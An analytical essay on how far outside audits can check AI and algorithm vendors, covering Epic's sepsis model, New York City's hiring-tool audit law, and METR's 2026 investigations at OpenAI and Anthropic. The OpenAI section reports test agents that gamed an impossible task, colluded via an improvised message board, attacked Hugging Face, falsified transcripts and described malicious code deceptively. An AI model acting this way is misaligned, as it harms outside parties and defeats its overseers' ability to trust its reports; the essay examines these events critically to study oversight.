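Epic Systems is the largest supplier of electronic records to American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published the first independent validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these.

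Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63, not far above chance. At the hospital's cut-off, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18 per cent of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Doctors were already treating many of the patients the model caught. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

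The two sets of figures differ mainly because Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the patient's score might jump at 12.15. An evaluation that counts this as a successful prediction credits the model with detecting what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened.

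Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis and that the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and its timing. A developer can report an honest figure that measures something different from what the customer wants to know, and the customer may not notice until it runs its own test.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that Michigan's cut-off was low, which suits a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms. The objection about tuning may be partly right. But the cut-off can't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer alerts, but it could only have increased the share of cases missed, which was already two-thirds.

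Epic also denied that its sepsis model was secret, telling Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, 2021) that customers could see the full mathematical formula and read about the model's accuracy and training. If so, hospitals had better access than almost any bank gets from its vendor. The formula was also fairly simple, a type of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. But a hospital could not tell from the formula how many of its own sepsis patients the model would miss. To find that out, it needed patient records and someone to analyse them.

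Later studies mostly supported Michigan's result. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined outside tests of several Epic models and compared them with the company's own figures:

| Epic model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
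| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Outside studies largely confirmed Epic's figure for deterioration, so a hospital can't assume that a developer exaggerates. Some of the outside studies also covered unusual groups, such as cancer patients, on whom a general model might do worse. The combined figures can't replace a local test, because the AUROC in the sepsis studies ranged from 0.54 at one hospital to 0.72 at two others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. Those hospitals would probably benefit most from an accurate model.

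### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and Epic lets each hospital tune it on that hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan's result fell below that range, very slightly. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits, so the improvement isn't just due to a different definition of sepsis.

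A model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms when the condition is rare. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. With the cut-off set to catch 60 per cent of cases, the model would flag about 25 of those 41. It would also flag 17 per cent of the other 959 visits, or about 163, so only 13 per cent of the flagged patients would have sepsis. The highest share at any of the four health systems was 26 per cent. Because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

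The hospitals also needed very different cut-offs to catch 60 per cent of cases, 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have missed more patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis patients met the definition before they had a usable score, and the researchers excluded them from the results.

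All four systems had tuned the model, so the study can't show how it performs at a hospital that installs it unchanged. The measured accuracy may also be a little too high, because patients counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might have prompted those orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which makes a large overestimate unlikely. They didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

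By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study.

### What vendors must tell hospitals

Epic's customers received some documentation before the law required any. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI reported on a study of how well these documents met expert guidelines. The documents for about 90 per cent of the models largely followed the dozen most common recommendations, such as stating the tool's purpose and training data. But the documents met barely 40 per cent of all 220 recommendations in 15 guidelines.

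In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule, HTI-1, that requires developers of certified health software to let users see 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply with that software. These include the data used in development, the steps taken to make the tool fair, its performance in outside validation, and the schedule for updates and further testing. The requirement has applied since the start of 2025.

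The rule sets no minimum accuracy, and it doesn't require the hospital to read the documents or test anything. A developer with no outside validation can say so. The rule also doesn't cover a company that sells a hospital a separate prediction tool but has no certified software. Even with full compliance, a hospital would have only the vendor's account, though it could still find a problem like the one at Michigan there. A reader who saw that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes would have had reason to ask how the model performed under another definition.

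The duty to disclose was in a regulation, so it was not repealed when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. The Association of Health Care Journalists nevertheless relayed a report that the revocation had halted key transparency requirements. In December 2025, the department proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove these disclosure requirements directly. It is unclear whether the department has finalized that change, and the proposal alone doesn't end the existing duties. A hospital that wants the information regardless could copy the list of items into its contract with the vendor.

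### New York City's audit law for hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool.

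The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio for each sex, race and combination of the two, measured against the group that the tool selects most often. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, though the published ratio would be evidence for a discrimination claim.

Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit and doesn't have to tell anyone.

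Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt or is ignoring the rules. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

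Nearly all the audits in the sample reported ratios above the 0.8 threshold. These published audits probably give too favourable a picture, because not every employer with a hiring tool published one, and an employer that sees a poor result in advance can stop using the tool or decide that it was never covered.

The city's enforcement did little to expose the missing audits. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the city's consumer and worker protection department relied largely on complaints, but received only two about hiring tools in the law's first two years. When state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 per cent of the calls about such tools never reached the right place. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

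A complaint system was always likely to fail here because rejected candidates know to complain about a missing audit only if they know that software scored them, and an employer that publishes no audit may well not have told them.

### How employers came to depend on vendors

The law places its duties on the employer, but the vendor usually has what an auditor needs, because it runs the tool and often stores the applications and scores from all its customers on its own servers. An employer that hires 30 people a year has too few candidates to compare groups meaningfully, especially combinations of sex and race. It may also lack records of candidates' race or sex, because many people decline to state them.

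The city's rules allow several employers to rely on one audit of their combined data. An employer can rely on the shared audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data. A vendor can therefore commission one audit for all its customers, which is cheaper than separate audits and gives the auditor a larger sample. The vendor may then hire the auditor and supply the data for an audit of its own product. The rules exclude auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the vendor, but they allow the vendor to pay for the audit.

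A combined audit can also hide one employer's results. Suppose ten employers each use the tool on 100 men and 100 women. It selects 50 men at every employer, but only 25 women at one of them, compared with 47 at each of the other nine. Perhaps that one employer set the tool up to favour candidates without career breaks. The combined ratio is 448 women to 500 men, or about 0.90. That employer can publish this figure although its own ratio is 0.50, which it may not know unless it asks the vendor for its own results.

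Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of the law for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The law gives an employer no right to demand its vendor's data. If the vendor refuses, the employer can stop using the tool or argue that the law doesn't cover it.

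## Investigations carried out on the developer's terms

Like New York's hiring auditors, outsiders who want to find out why a large AI developer's models caused harm usually depend on the company for data and have to accept its terms. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models, carried out such investigations at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. It had far more access than the lender in the running example could expect, but each company could remove any non-public information from METR's published report.

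### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws by launching tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. The test, called ExploitGym, gave many of them tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Some agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the site for sharing models.

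The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and published their report on 26 August. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation and note that California's reporting duty didn't apply to the incident. OpenAI didn't pay METR a fee but gave the team about $400,000 worth of free computing time on its models.

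The investigation changed the public account of the attack. Early reports, including The Decoder's, said that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. After studying the agents' written reasoning, METR concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, although OpenAI had not set up such a check.

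### Questions and dates that OpenAI excluded

The agreement of 29 July limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. The last question, which OpenAI requested, is reasonable because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way. But it directs attention to the test, while the agreement excluded the question of how OpenAI's training had produced such behaviour.

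The investigators also could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies worked. An operator deciding whether to use OpenAI's models would probably want to know whether something similar could happen again. The operator can't learn that from the report, because it depends on the excluded topics.

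OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, but the investigators were not allowed to check this claim. The end date has better support, because Hugging Face separately reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later.

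OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. Both were outside the investigation's scope. The report therefore covers one week of a longer series of events and can't show whether the agents' behaviour that week was new or whether it got worse afterwards. An auditor who saw only one week of the lender's refusals could likewise describe them accurately and still not know when a problem began.

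### What the records could show

For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search was likely to miss agents that had used the message board without joining the attack. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a larger set by searching for agents that had used the main message board. OpenAI still ran this search, but its simplicity left the company less choice over what to include. In total, the team had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

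To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of that activity. If OpenAI had withheld many transcripts, the investigators would have found messages whose authors were missing from the transcripts. They could not have detected this if OpenAI had altered the messages and transcripts to match, but altering this much material in two weeks would have been hard.

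In a forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, so the attack's existence and approximate scale don't rely on OpenAI's word. But Hugging Face could not see what the agents wrote to themselves, so the findings about motives depend on OpenAI's records.

About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most informative experiments. For example, the team could not put the model in the same situation with a solvable task to see whether it still looked for ways to cheat. The conclusion that impossible tasks drove the cheating is plausible, but without such a comparison it relies mainly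 on the agents' own reasoning.

**Falsified transcripts.** The agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR knows that its search missed some cases. The falsifications do little to weaken the finding that agents attacked Hugging Face, since an agent would have no clear reason to invent evidence against itself. They matter more for METR's failure to find large-scale concealment, because successful concealment would leave the least evidence. METR argues that if very ambitious attempts had succeeded, it would have expected to see some moderately ambitious ones too. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive.

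The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents deleted or edited messages but can't rule it out.

**Reading by AI agents.** Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, three people reading full-time at a normal speed would need more than ten years to finish. The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that ran the other attackers, about 5 per cent of the total.

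These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one attacker submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, the first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

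METR warns that the anecdotes in its report may make the attackers look too innocent, or too impressive and well coordinated. It also can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled its team, though the team noticed no specific case. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the anecdotes, because the team could check samples of them. As a safeguard, another developer's model could read a random selection of the same transcripts, though OpenAI might not want a competitor's model to process them.

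### Who controlled the wording

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report. METR had secured the right to describe the terms of its work in general, and it states that the report notes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

OpenAI also let METR quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. It marks the paraphrases and says where it was unsure what an agent meant. But its account of the agents' motives depends on exact wording, and readers can't tell whether a paraphrase is fair.

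The company commented on the draft too, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, METR explains that it depends on good relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It admits that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive claims. The admission is unusually candid, but METR doesn't say which judgements were affected, so readers can't allow for them. Upstart's monitor had better terms, since it had the final say over its reports.

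### Whether METR was independent

Critics argue that an investigation can't be independent if the company under investigation sets the questions, supplies the records, edits the result and decides whether to invite the same people again. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a similar case about METR's work at another company, arguing that METR has too few staff and that the company can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to decline such work.

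METR judged that OpenAI was very forthcoming and that the exercise set an excellent precedent. After METR complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited its team back twice, and nine OpenAI researchers answered questions at a busy time. No law required this, and OpenAI could have published only its own account.

An auditor's independence depends on who controls its pay, the scope of its work and its report. METR controlled its pay, since it takes no fees from the companies for such work, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. OpenAI controlled the scope, and neither side fully controlled the report. METR was therefore not fully independent, and Gyges is right that it could not have forced OpenAI to do anything. But in its report METR corrected the early account of the agents' motives and described the report's weaknesses in detail,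 which would be odd in publicity for OpenAI.

METR is under pressure mainly because it needs repeated access. Its list of publications includes six reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and systems between March and November 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic was instead meant to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The investigators had much more time, but the company removed much more of the evidence from the published result.

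| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Three people for six days on site | About two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks |
| Main evidence | Transcripts, messages and conversations with nine researchers | Internal test scores, data on computing and staffing, and about 15 interviews |
| Use of the unreleased models studied | Not possible for the main model | METR did not ask for it |
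| Redactions | None important to the conclusions, except where noted | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The staffing figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) amount to about 140 working days, compared with 18 at OpenAI.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

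Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This is plausible, because a description of what makes one laboratory faster could well help another.

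### What readers could still verify

Readers can check some of the Anthropic assessment. It uses a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers can therefore see that the benchmark evidence alone doesn't firmly establish a doubling.

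Outsiders can look up the scores of released models, but these don't settle whether AI progress has undergone a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The scores of unreleased models make the case for a lasting acceleration more convincing, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun those tests.

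METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't assess METR's interpretation of the missing material. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is very important for judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR's estimate that AI causes about 80 per cent of the speed-up also relies partly on evidence readers can't see.

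The access did produce one important discovery. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the private estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact, but it let METR contradict it publicly on this important point.

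For the OpenAI investigation, readers have Hugging Face's account of the attack, OpenAI's report and METR's description of its methods. They don't have the transcripts, so they can't count the agents again or reclassify their reasoning. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Any agreement between the two reports is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings and METR worked from OpenAI's data.

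### What investigators now ask for

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a list of what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder's summary, outside researchers should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They should also be able to see complete transcripts or recreate the original conditions, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

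OpenAI provided most of the transcripts and the conversations with staff, but not the main model or the training data, which an investigator would need to explain the behaviour. Training records could show, for instance, that agents had often received high scores after cheating in the same way. METR would also like *ablation tests*, in which researchers retrain the model without part of the training data and check whether the behaviour disappears. These would give much stronger evidence of a cause, but retraining a large model is expensive, so developers will probably agree to very few.

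Some developers are offering longer access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The following month, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received it. Such access could let them notice problems that a company would not think to mention. Gyges objects to the bank comparison because a bank supervisor has legal authority, while METR has only Anthropic's permission. The auditors under the White House accord will be in much the same position as METR.

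Access also doesn't help much if nobody agrees on what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies rarely make claims about this precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra, who was one of the investigators at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety standards can't develop if outsiders have to rely on judgements they can't examine. If the evidence is public, other researchers can correct and improve the investigators' methods.

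### Rating how much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* for how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest covers time-limited audits of particular systems. The highest requires continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The OpenAI investigation would presumably rank near the bottom, because the team had six days and depended on OpenAI for almost all its records.

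Such a rating would help someone who sees only the words "independently assessed" in a company's announcement, but a single level can hide important differences. METR learned a great deal in its 11 weeks at Anthropic and may have good reason to be confident in its conclusion, but the public has much less evidence. A rating could therefore have separate levels for how much the auditor saw and how much of that readers can check.

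### How accident investigators work

Companies don't set the terms of civil aviation accident investigations in the US. The law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate, and the Board decides what to examine. It can enter premises, inspect records and wreckage, and issue subpoenas. Manufacturers and airlines join its investigations because they know the aircraft best, but they can't veto the Board's conclusions. A body with these powers could have extended the OpenAI investigation back to May, examined the training records and questioned any employee.

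The Board can't fine a company or ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, which the transport authorities must answer but may decline to follow. The law restricts what the Board can publish about trade secrets, and the Board's conclusions aren't admissible as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Major investigations commonly take one to two years, a long time in the life of an AI model.

The Board also can't obtain records that don't exist. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the Board wanted to know who had removed and refitted the panel at the factory. Boeing could find no record of the work, and the security camera footage had been overwritten. Boeing later gave reporters non-public details of the investigation, and the Board cut off the company's access to the information investigators were gathering. METR could not have imposed a comparable penalty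 on OpenAI.

An AI incident would be easier to investigate than a plane crash in one respect, because investigators can run an exact copy of the model in the same conditions as often as they like, if the developer has kept the model and its environment. A law could require developers to preserve both after a serious incident, and a secure enclave might let investigators use the model without being able to copy it.

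AI incidents would be harder to investigate than plane crashes in some ways. Everyone notices a plane crash, but the operator of a model may not realise that anything has gone wrong, so a legal duty to investigate would need a clear trigger and a reliable way to detect incidents. The investigating body would also need experts who don't work for the developers, and there may be few of them. It would still have to read billions of words and deal with records that the agents had falsified. For now, the closest thing to such powers over a frontier developer may be a parliamentary inquiry. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get the full assessment.

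An accident board would be unlikely to investigate a model that wrongly refused loans, so the lender should settle the terms of any investigation in its contract with the vendor, before any dispute. The contract could require the vendor to keep the exact model version and logs after a serious complaint, and to let an investigator chosen by the lender run that version and question the vendor's staff. The vendor could ask for trade secrets to be removed from the investigator's report, but the investigator should decide the final wording and say where anything is missing.
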